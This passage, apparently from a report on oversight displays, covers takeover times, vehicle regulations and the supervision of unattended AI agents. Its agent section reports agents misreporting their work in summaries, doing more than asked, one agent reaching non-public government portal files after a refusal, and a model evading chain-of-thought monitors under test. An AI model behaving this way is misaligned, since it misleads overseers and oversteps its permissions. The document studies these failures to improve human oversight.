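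The same range is possible for decisions about individual cases. When a maintenance system predicts that a pump will fail, the plant operator can reject the warning, change the decision for that pump, or temporarily raise the threshold at which pressure variation counts as a fault. She might also deliberately ignore the warning, with a spare pump ready, to learn how reliable the predictions are.

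An interface for intervening has to let people see the relevant part of the process, present the possible interventions clearly, and make each one quick to start, end and reverse. Herrmann does not want people to use it constantly, and thinks a system that operators have to correct repeatedly should be reconfigured or replaced. He also wants interventions to end automatically, so that nobody can forget to switch the system back.

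However, a hold that ends automatically creates another upcoming action. If the operator holds the dose at 2.8 mg/L for an hour, the controller will start changing it again at 03:10 whether or not she remembers. Without a notice, this uncommanded mode change could surprise her, as a similar one surprised Degani when his cruise control re-engaged. The screen should show "Held by operator until 03:10, then automatic dosing" for the whole hour, with a button to extend the hold.

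### The notice budget

A veto works only if the operator has time to use it. The warning time needed is the total time the operator takes to notice the message, understand it, decide what to do and act. The figures below are for an imaginary driver travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h).

| Step | Seconds | Running total | Distance travelled by then (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 | 2 | 60 |
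| Understand | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Decide | 3 | 10 | 300 |
| Act | 2 | 12 | 360 |

This driver needs 12 seconds, or 360 metres, to start braking or steering. The car then needs more time to respond. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it takes another 6 seconds and 90 metres to stop.

Now suppose that the car can predict a problem only 6 seconds ahead, which is 180 metres at this speed. When the car reaches the problem, the driver has noticed the warning and spent four seconds trying to understand it. Announcing the same action in larger letters won't fix this. The designer has four better options:

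- **Shorten the steps.** A sound might cut noticing to 1 second, and "Brake: stopped car ahead" might cut understanding to 2 and deciding to 1. With 2 seconds to act, the total is exactly 6. This leaves no margin, and the car still has to slow down.
- **Let the car respond.** It needs 90 metres to stop, so it can spend up to 3 seconds confirming the problem and still stop within 180 metres. But braking hard for a false detection could cause a crash behind.
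- **Drive more slowly.** If the limit is that the sensors see only 180 metres ahead, then at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) the driver gets the full 12 seconds.
- **Warn about conditions instead of events.** A map may show roadworks two kilometres ahead, which is 67 seconds at 30 metres a second. The car cannot predict which cone will confuse it, but it can ask the driver to get ready.

If none of these is acceptable, the system should not operate in conditions where it depends on the driver to step in. Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion about plant failures that develop within seconds.

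Designers should set the time budget to what nearly all drivers can meet, not to an average, and should measure it in people who are doing whatever the system allows. If the budget is a median of 12 seconds, half of all drivers will need longer.

### Takeover times

Handing back control is often the upcoming action with the highest stakes. The operator then has to understand the situation and take over, not just approve or reject a plan. For example, a driver who has been reading has to find out where the car is, what the traffic is doing and why the system is handing over, and then drive.

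In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been monitoring the car took a median of about 4.5 seconds, and those who had been reading a magazine took about 6. The slowest took more than 20 seconds, so a seven-second notice would have been too short for them, though long enough for the typical driver.

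*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a larger review by Zhang and colleagues, covered 129 studies. Drivers took over more slowly if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. They took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request used sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Participants who have just practised may therefore take over faster than an owner whose car hands back control for the first time in a year.

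Drivers can take over quickly but badly. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers or brakes, which can happen before the driver has checked for a car alongside. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where a mistake cannot hurt anyone.

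A takeover message should include what the driver needs to do, how much time is left and what the car will do in the meantime, for example, "Take the wheel: roadworks in 600 m. Car will steer for 10 more seconds, then slow to a stop." It should also include any correction the system is applying, as the autopilot was doing in Norman's fuel-leak case.

Letting operators choose when to take back control can also help. The National Academies report that people can anticipate and prepare for a change in the level of automation if they make it themselves, though they may sometimes be too busy to do it. For example, a driver could accept a planned handover on a straight stretch of road, a minute before the car has to stop driving itself.

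### What UN vehicle regulations require

The UN has different rules for cars that let drivers stop watching the road and cars that do not. UN Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may do something else until the car issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start bringing itself to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, unless there has been a severe failure. When the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. A car that travels at 30 metres per second for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 410 metres to stop.

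The imaginary driver needs 12 seconds to take over, two more than the ten seconds of notice. The car keeps driving during those ten seconds and then slows down, so the late driver takes over a slowing car. A safe response when the driver doesn't react can therefore matter more than a few extra seconds of notice.

Other details of the regulation keep changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a supplement that limits lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. *Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)*, a draft standard derived from R157 by India's Automotive Industry Standards Committee, requires built-in screens used for other activities to switch off as soon as the car demands a takeover. This could shorten the "notice" step, although a driver's own phone would stay on.

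Regulation 171 contains no such transfer, because the driver remains responsible throughout. UNECE instead set limits on how long the car may let a driver look away. Under the 2024 text, these are the latest permitted times above 10 km/h:

| Seconds after the driver looks away | What the car must have done | Distance at 30 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Warned the driver to look at the road | 150 |
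| 8 | Strengthened the warning, with sound or vibration | 240 |
| 13 | Told the driver to take direct control | 390 |
| 18 | Started to bring the car to a safe stop | 540 |

The regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, a pattern that Ford's monitoring system missed in the San Antonio crash. But it lets them choose the method, and a look back at the road can count if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds, the length of the glance that reset Ford's timer.

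For manoeuvres that the system starts itself, the 2024 text set a minimum of three seconds' notice "where possible". A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 90 metres in that time, and the imaginary driver would still be working out what the message meant. The regulation assumes that drivers are already watching and lets them override the car during the manoeuvre, so they may be able to stop a lane change after it has begun. Even so, three seconds' notice is better described as a warning than as a chance to veto the manoeuvre.

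The rules on these manoeuvres have since changed. A supplement recorded by GlobalAutoRegs removed references to them from the original version to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. The first series of amendments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), provides for them and also allows cars to omit some requests to hold the wheel. It became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that the responsible working party sent forward a second series for a vote in June 2026 and further supplements for a vote in November. Manufacturers therefore have to check which series applies to their vehicles.

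Some people question whether the change is safe. Norway's representative had reservations about the second series because hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them. The task force's chair replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, written for the European Transport Safety Council, Mütze argues for a ban until scientists agree that the functions are safe. He points out that drivers would be responsible for a collision caused by a manoeuvre they had not made. Giving drivers longer notice of a manoeuvre would partly meet this objection, but only if they were watching the road.

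### Helping a returning operator catch up

People who return to a screen after an interruption may not realise how much they have missed. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, review experiments in which people monitored aircraft on a simulated military display. After interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, people without an aid missed as many as 48 per cent of the significant changes. They missed 30 per cent even when they had watched without interruption. People also tend to overestimate their ability to notice changes, so they may not look for help.

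Replaying the missed period at high speed worked worse than providing no aid. People still had to find the changes for themselves, and they missed new ones while watching the replay. A table beside the map that automatically listed each change worked better. Users could sort it by importance, and selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. When the display instead circled every changed aircraft on the map, people took 29 per cent longer to find the critical changes than with the table. The researchers had designed the table themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

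At the water plant, an operator back from a 25-minute sampling trip could see "Analyser stopped responding, 02:14" at the top of such a list and a routine pump change at the bottom. The list covers only what has already happened, so she would also need to see the next action.

Porathe combines the two in a sketch for people who supervise several unmanned ships from the shore. An earlier project had assumed about six ships for each operator in quiet waters, with ten minutes an hour for each ship. When an alarm calls the operator to one of them, the display always has the same layout, so that people can learn where to look:

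- an icon for the kind of problem, such as another ship coming close or a mechanical failure;
- the visibility, wind and current;
- a short description of the problem and the collision rule that applies;
- the planned action, with a countdown and a button to carry it out immediately;
- a map or camera view.

In his example, another ship should give way but has not, and the automation will take avoiding action in 36 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to reach the console and another 12 to notice, understand, decide and act, 4 seconds are left. The ship acts even if the operator is late or never responds, or the connection fails. The sketch would need an equally prominent way to stop or change the action, because a button that only starts it sooner doesn't help an operator who disagrees with it.

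This display is an untested concept. A related paper, *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, proposes running a copy of the ship's AI on shore to keep the operator informed during short losses of contact. The copy's output would have to be clearly marked as an estimate, or the operator could be misled as the officers of the Royal Majesty were. MUNIN's *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (2015) describes tests of an earlier shore control centre as mostly successful. Tests of its support for remote manoeuvring were not fully successful, so watching a ship from shore may be easier than taking it over.

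The National Academies pointed out that transparency in general helps only once a person is paying attention to the system, and the same limitation applies to all these displays. A catch-up display still needs an alert to bring the operator to it.

### When the plan changes or misleads

An operator who needs 12 seconds to respond to a plan cannot use one that changes every five seconds. Mallard reduces this problem by repairing only the part of a plan that causes a conflict and by forbidding some reversals. Once it has moved an aircraft to the right to avoid another, it may move it further right but not back to the left until the two have passed. A display can also hold the next action steady for at least the notice budget, except when safety requires a change. If the plan changes within that time, the screen should mark what is different, such as "Descend, was: hold level", and give the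 operator the full response time again where possible.

Showing too many planned actions clutters the display. Fifteen aircraft with four planned actions each would put 60 markers on a controller's map. Showing only the next action for each aircraft would leave 15, and showing only those due in the next five minutes might leave six. The controller should be able to bring back the rest by selecting an aircraft. However, St. John and Smallman found that the right amount to show depends on what people are doing. When supervising a mission, people did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until requested. An operator returning to the task may therefore need a fuller display for a minute or two than one who has been watching throughout.

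A sensible-looking plan can also reassure operators when it should not. Mallard's simulation depends on accurate aircraft positions and weather data, and errors in either will carry over into its decisions. Its planned paths could then look well separated while the real aircraft were converging. Automation relying on the drifting chlorine analyser would also produce a convincing plan. Porathe acknowledges a similar gap in his design, because the display appears only if the automation has detected a problem.

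The display therefore needs to show an independent reading beside the forecast, such as one from the latest hand sample or a second radar. It should also state the most important assumption, for example "Assumes analyser is correct; last checked by hand 9 hours ago", so that the operator knows what to check before letting the action go ahead.

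## Displays for AI agents that work unattended

The chlorine operator can check a forecast against a water sample taken by hand, which doesn't depend on the controller. Someone who supervises a language-model agent often has only text to look at, and the agent wrote much of it.

Suppose an accounts clerk leaves an agent to work through 600 overdue invoices overnight. The agent matches payments to invoices, corrects customer records and emails reminders. In the morning the clerk has a long log and a short summary. The clerk may also have several agents. If ten agents each took an action every 20 seconds, a clerk who watched them all night would have two seconds to judge each action.

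People use agents partly so they do not have to watch the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool in which an agent operates a web browser. Eight of the 12 people in their first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else and review its work later.

### Mode, status and upcoming actions for an agent

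An agent's mode is mainly what it may do without asking. The clerk might let the agent correct records but not send emails. However, software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to. The clerk's agent, for example, could use its permission to correct records to tidy the addresses of customers who owe nothing. The display should therefore show the scope of the task next to the permissions.

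An agent's status includes whether it is working, waiting or stuck. A stuck agent is hard to recognise because one that keeps retrying a failed step can produce as much text as one making progress. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The time since the agent last finished an item is a better sign. If an agent is processing invoices that normally take a minute each, "212 of 600 done, last one 38 minutes ago" shows that something is wrong.

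If an agent working overnight stops at 23:10 to ask about one invoice and the clerk doesn't see the question until 08:10, the agent loses nine hours. It should set that invoice aside and continue with the others, and the display should list the question with the time it arose.

For upcoming actions, the clerk most needs to know which ones cannot be undone. The agent can reverse a corrected record if the database keeps the old value, but it cannot recall an email. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in each permission prompt whether the user could recover from the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions where possible, for example by writing drafts or doing a dry run. The clerk's panel might read:

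- **May do without asking:** read and correct records
- **Task:** overdue invoices only
- **Status:** working, 212 of 600 done, last one finished at 02:31
- **Waiting for you:** two invoices have the same number (since 23:10)
- **Next:** write 40 reminders as drafts
- **Cannot be undone:** sending the reminders, which needs your approval

### Permission modes in current products

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, defines a permission mode as the set of actions the agent can take in a session without asking first. The status bar shows the name of the active mode.

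| Label in the status bar | What goes ahead without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual mode on | Few actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network |
| Accept edits on | File edits, and operations such as moving and deleting files |
| Plan mode on | Reading and planning, without edits to the user's source files |
| Auto mode on | Actions that a second AI model has reviewed and allowed |
| Don't ask on | Only actions that the user has approved in advance |
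| Bypass permissions on | Everything |

The mode is always visible, as it should be, but two of the labels could mislead. Anthropic's documentation defines "Don't ask" as denying whatever the user has not already approved, but the label sounds like permission to do anything. "Accept edits" covers deleting files, though it sounds as if it covers only changes to their contents. Misreading "Accept edits" is more dangerous, because the user could lose a file.

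The way users switch modes could also cause a mode error. Users press Shift+Tab to move through the modes in an order that Anthropic sets out. Two presses lead from manual mode to plan mode, but from auto mode they lead to "accept edits". A user who presses twice out of habit, expecting the agent only to plan, may have allowed it to change and delete files.

By default, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and command, so a user could not leave it alone for long. Anthropic introduced an automatic alternative as a preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on 10 July.

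Magentic-UI, as described in its researchers' 2026 paper, gives the plan more prominence. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser at any time, and approve irreversible actions. The screen shows the plan, a description of each action, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. Four participants wanted to answer approval requests with an alternative, instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion.

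OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users choose between approving one action and giving broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. Such a standing approval can create a hidden state. Two sessions may look the same, although the agent will run a command immediately in one and ask first in the other. Under Degani's check, the display should show the difference, for example by listing standing approvals with a button to cancel each one.

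### The agent's summary and independent records

One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study used the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held two. In another task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Six of them got an answer based on a youth price that the agent had estimated because it could not find the real one, and only three noticed.

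Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also found differences between what agents reported and what they did. One developer had the impression that 10 per cent of the agent's explanations were wrong, but said that the agent gave the wrong ones too confidently for the developer to identify them.

An agent's summary is weak feedback because it can contain the same mistake as the work. If the agent misreads a web page, it will probably base both its answer and its summary on the misreading, and write both fluently. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's two position estimates agreed because they shared the same error.

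Displays should therefore draw on records that the agent did not write and cannot alter. For the clerk, these might show:

| Question | Agent's summary | Outside record |
|---|---|---|
| Did it deal with every invoice? | "All 600 invoices processed" | The database logged changes to 588 |
| Did the reminders arrive? | "40 reminders sent" | The mail server returned three as undeliverable |
| Did it change anything else? | Nothing mentioned | The database logged 12 changed addresses |

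The software that runs the agent usually keeps its own log of the commands the agent issued. This log is better evidence than the summary, but it may show only that the agent tried to send an email. The mail server records what happened to the email after that.

Records kept outside the agent do not show why it acted. The database log would look normal even if the agent had treated every part payment as payment in full. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses this problem with AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring programs can find important choices that an agent did not point out to the user, along with the evidence for them. A display could list such choices, for example "Treated 31 part payments as full payment", with a link to the invoices.

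Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, as they work. Developers use other programs to monitor this text because it may reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the model card, quoted by The Stack, the company reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought could be monitored compared with earlier models. OpenAI also said that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

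The finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Worrying reasoning gives operators a reason to investigate, but they can't rely on harmless-looking reasoning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

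### An Australian government portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time.

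| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |

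OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It had started the review because of a separate July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Without that incident, OpenAI might have discovered the access even later.

The known harm was limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records, and officials said the portal held aggregated statistics. But for 12 weeks Services Australia did not know about the weakness, so it had no reason to repair it or check whether anyone else had used it.

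Better feedback at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal initially refused the agent's request. Software could search network records for a refusal followed by successful access to the same system, and alert somebody the same day. Some of these alerts would be false, because *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when denied permission, and often the other way will be harmless.

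OpenAI knew about the access for the next 29 days without telling the agency, a delay that no display would have prevented. OpenAI later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email then sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Organisations that run agents need to decide in advance whom to tell about an incident, by what route and how soon.

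### What people notice

Several studies have tested whether people catch agents' mistakes when they do look.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's step-by-step plan and then followed its execution. The agent used GPT-3.5, now an old model. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the result showed that involvement in planning did not lead people to trust the agent appropriately. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants using live websites. Plan-based methods were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did not help people equally well to correct those that still occurred.

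A good plan can prevent some mistakes without helping anyone notice the rest. It may even lead people to check less afterwards. Developers in Dhanorkar's study often treated the plan as a faithful account of the work and reviewed it instead of the code. The display should mark where the agent departed from the plan.

**Approval prompts.** *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that approval becomes routine. It covers 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on detailed comments fell by 22 per cent. Over the same period and in the same projects, their approval of code written by people fell, and the typical size of the agents' submissions did not change. Some of the rise in approvals may have come from reviewers learning which tasks to give to agents,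 and the figures do not show how many defects they missed. Even so, both changes are what one would expect if reviewers were reading less carefully.

Prompts can also leave out what people need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. A prompt that read "Deletes 212 files, no backup" would be much easier to judge. Because the study only covered reports of damage, it does not show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

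**Live monitoring.** The developers in Dhanorkar's study rarely watched agents at work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so other workplaces may differ. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Supervision did help the agents avoid manipulation, but largely because people stopped the task when something unexpected happened. Placing each planned step beside the action it produced might reduce the switching.

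**Finished work.** In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

People fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but the checks often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

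An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference is weak evidence. Success also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result is still a reason to tell operators how their past approvals turned out. The study also suggests that displays should show what a passed check covers. A message such as "Checks passed; refunds not tested" would have given people something specific to test.

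Grunde-McLaughlin's final study tested a display of this general kind. It listed the task's requirements, with ticks for those the agent had met, and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used both this display and the original one:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
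| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With 12 participants, the difference in accuracy is too small to mean much. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, but more worrying. The researchers ticked each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even when the record was wrong, so participants may have seen green ticks beside false statements. A display should show a tick only when an outside record confirms that the requirement was met, and otherwise show "Agent reports this; not checked".

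### Human or automated monitoring

Some researchers conclude that people should not try to follow agents' work in detail. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one supervisor cannot review every decision by a fleet of agents, so the supervisor's job becomes deciding which agents need attention. Software would summarise each agent's goals, state, recent actions and pending decisions, and refer some decisions to a person.

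OpenAI's review of past runs covered "billions" of them. A person who spent one second on each, without a break, would need more than 30 years for every billion. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that reviewers tire, so sending them too many decisions can make the system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model already takes the user's place for most decisions.

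The studies of people's performance partly support this argument. They show that people miss a lot, but not that an automated monitor would catch what they miss. A monitor that reads only the agent's account can be misled by it, as a person can, and Astra shows that newer models will not necessarily be easier to monitor. A filter can also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarms did.

The two sides may disagree less in practice than in principle. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines mandatory human review at fixed points with reviews triggered by unusual behaviour or rising costs. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggest that people move towards a similar combination themselves, since experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* raises the possibility that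 AI should sometimes monitor people instead, as a spelling checker does. This keeps people engaged, but they lose the benefit of leaving the work to an agent.

The clerk's ten agents take 14,400 actions in an eight-hour night, so automated filtering seems unavoidable. If a monitor flags 1 per cent of them, the clerk will need nearly five hours to review the 144 flagged actions at two minutes each. Even a filtered list may therefore need ranking by how much harm each action could do.

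The clerk could also test the filter by checking 20 randomly chosen unflagged actions a night. If 300 checks over 15 nights revealed no mistakes, the clerk could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of unflagged actions were wrong, but 1 per cent is still more than 140 actions a night. Sampling can reveal that a monitor has stopped working or keeps missing a common mistake, but it is a poor safeguard against rare, irreversible mistakes. The clerk should therefore approve the 40 reminders personally, on a screen that compares them with the bank's latest payments and marks any customer who has already paid.

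## Testing whether the display keeps operators informed

The clerk can test an automated monitor by checking a sample of the actions it did not flag. Testing a display is harder because the result also depends on the people using it. An attentive volunteer who has just read the instructions will probably find the mode, status and next action within seconds, but that is weak evidence that a tired operator will notice a change in one of them after three uneventful hours.

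### A test for the chlorine display

Suppose the water company has 30 operators and a simulator of the control room. Following HFES's advice on testing, the company should test the display with operators who will work the night shift, including newer ones, rather than the engineers who designed it. In the test, each operator works alone at night, answers the phone, takes samples and fills in the log. Nothing goes wrong for at least two hours, and the time of the failure varies so that operators cannot tell each other when to expect it.

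The experimenter then introduces one of these failures:

| Failure | What happens | What the display shows | Operator passes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | The analyser drifts upwards by 0.1 mg/L every 20 minutes, and the controller cuts the dose by the same amount | No alert, but the water seems to be using up less chlorine than normal | Correcting the dose within 60 minutes |
| Uncommanded mode change | In a storm, the dose reaches the software limit of 3.0 mg/L and stays there | The label changes to "Automatic dosing, at upper limit" | Raising the limit or taking over within 60 minutes |
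| Unwanted planned action | A faulty reading leads the system to plan a cut from 2.0 to 1.0 mg/L | A notice of the cut, for 25 minutes beforehand | Cancelling the cut before it happens |

The process determines the deadlines. In the drift, for example, the dose falls from 2.0 to 1.7 mg/L in an hour. The water uses up 1.2 mg/L, so any water dosed after that hour will leave the tank with less than the minimum of 0.5 mg/L. An operator who misses the deadline has another 40 minutes to stop the supply before that water reaches customers. The company should record such a stop separately as a late rescue, since it keeps people safe but leaves them without water.

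The company should set its pass criteria before the test. Otherwise, if 26 of the 30 operators catch a failure, a team that has already paid for the display will be tempted to call 87 per cent a good result. The criteria should include a limit on unnecessary interventions, because an operator who took over every half hour would catch most failures but make the automation pointless. Some sessions should contain no failure, so that the company can measure how often operators intervene unnecessarily.

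HFES also proposes a benchmark that operation with the AI system should be at least as safe as manual operation, both when the system works and when it fails. For this comparison, another group would run the simulated plant by hand with the same drifting analyser. The analyser could mislead them too, so the comparison would show whether the AI system makes the drift harder to catch.

An operator who has just met one failure will watch for another, much as the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review took over faster after some practice, so only the first failure fairly tests an unsuspecting operator. The company could bring people back weeks later for the other two failures, or use three groups of ten, each starting with a different failure.

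### How many operators

Even if all 30 operators catch the drift in time, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. If that rate were *p*, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 9.5 per cent, so 9.5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Operators tested, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
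|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To show that the failure rate is no more than 1 per cent, the company would need 299 operators to succeed and none to fail. If one failed, it would need to test 473 in all. Testing 30 people ten times each would not be equivalent, because ten successes by one careful operator are weak evidence of how a less careful colleague would perform. If the company splits its 30 operators into groups of ten, the upper bound for each failure is 26 per cent.

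Whether 9.5 per cent is good enough depends on how often operators will have to step in. If the analyser drifts twice a year, the plant could send out unsafe water about once in five years. With a bound of 1 per cent, it could do so about once in 50 years. A company that cannot accept a risk of once in five years and cannot find 299 operators to test needs a safeguard that does not depend on operators.

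Small tests are much better at showing that a display is bad than that it is good. If one operator in five would miss the drift, the chance that all 30 operators in a test catch it is about 0.1 per cent.

### Measuring what operators know

To improve the display, a designer needs to know what the operator understood, which a pass or a fail does not show. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is one way to find out. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions at each level of awareness. At the water plant, these might be "What is the dose?", "Is the water using up more chlorine than normal?" and "When will the pump reach its maximum?" The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record.

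SAGAT requires people to answer from memory, so it can underrate an operator who does not remember a figure but knows where to find it. The method is also unsuitable for a running plant because each freeze interrupts the work. A question about the analyser may lead the operator to check it, so the experimenter should ask about many topics, in sessions that do not measure detection time.

Alternatively, the experimenter can ask questions while the work continues and the screens stay on. Someone playing a manager might phone to ask whether the dose will have to go up before morning. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator either knew it or could find it easily. But the call is an extra task, and a slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy. The question can also draw the operator's attention to something they had missed.

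Questionnaires take less effort, and many studies use them. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness after the task. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies showed that such ratings hardly correlate with objective measures. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* lists several reasons. People get little feedback on their awareness, do not know what information they have missed, and may have a poor mental model to judge by. They can also get good outcomes by luck despite poor awareness, so experience does not reliably correct their self-ratings.

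Different measures of situation awareness can give different results for the same display. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) report in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that one experiment used both SAGAT and SART, and only the SAGAT scores improved with more transparency. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Self-ratings are still useful alongside objective scores because comparing the two identifies operators who are confident but wrong, and so see no reason to check.

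Eye tracking does not interrupt operators, but it records only where they look, not what they understand. In Mumaw's study, nine pilots looked at a label for the wrong mode and did nothing about it. The length of a look is also ambiguous. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked longer at a display when it contained more information, which could mean that they were learning more or that they found it harder to read.

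Detection time is closer to what the company cares about, but the average can mislead because it leaves out operators who never notice the drift. If four operators notice it after 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes and a fifth never does, the average is 25 minutes. The miss is the most important result, so the test report should give the number of misses first.

Takeover quality needs to be measured separately from takeover speed, because drivers who take over quickly can still drive badly. At the water plant, the experimenter could record how long the chlorine level stays outside its limits after the operator steps in, and how many corrections the operator makes before the level settles.

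### Inferring mode awareness from behaviour

*Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) describes another problem with tests of mode displays. Researchers in automated driving often treat correct behaviour as evidence that drivers knew the mode, and incorrect behaviour as evidence of confusion. In the paper's example, a driver answers a text message while using a system that requires constant attention. The driver may believe that the car needs no supervision, or may know that it does and text anyway. A clearer mode display could help only a driver who is confused about the mode.

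Correct behaviour doesn't prove that an operator knows the mode either. Someone who is wrong about the mode may do the right thing by chance or because the interface nudged them into it. Plum and Shi expect chance successes to be unlikely. Such successes may be more common than they expect, since a driver who always watches the road will behave correctly in any mode.

Researchers disagree on what mode awareness covers. Some definitions include only the active mode, while others also include the other modes available in the car. Plum and Shi, following Kurpiers and colleagues, distinguish knowing which mode is active from knowing what each mode does, and a driver can have either kind of knowledge without the other. The pilots who saw "HOLD" before the Asiana crash would have needed a clearer explanation of the mode, which a brighter label would not have provided.

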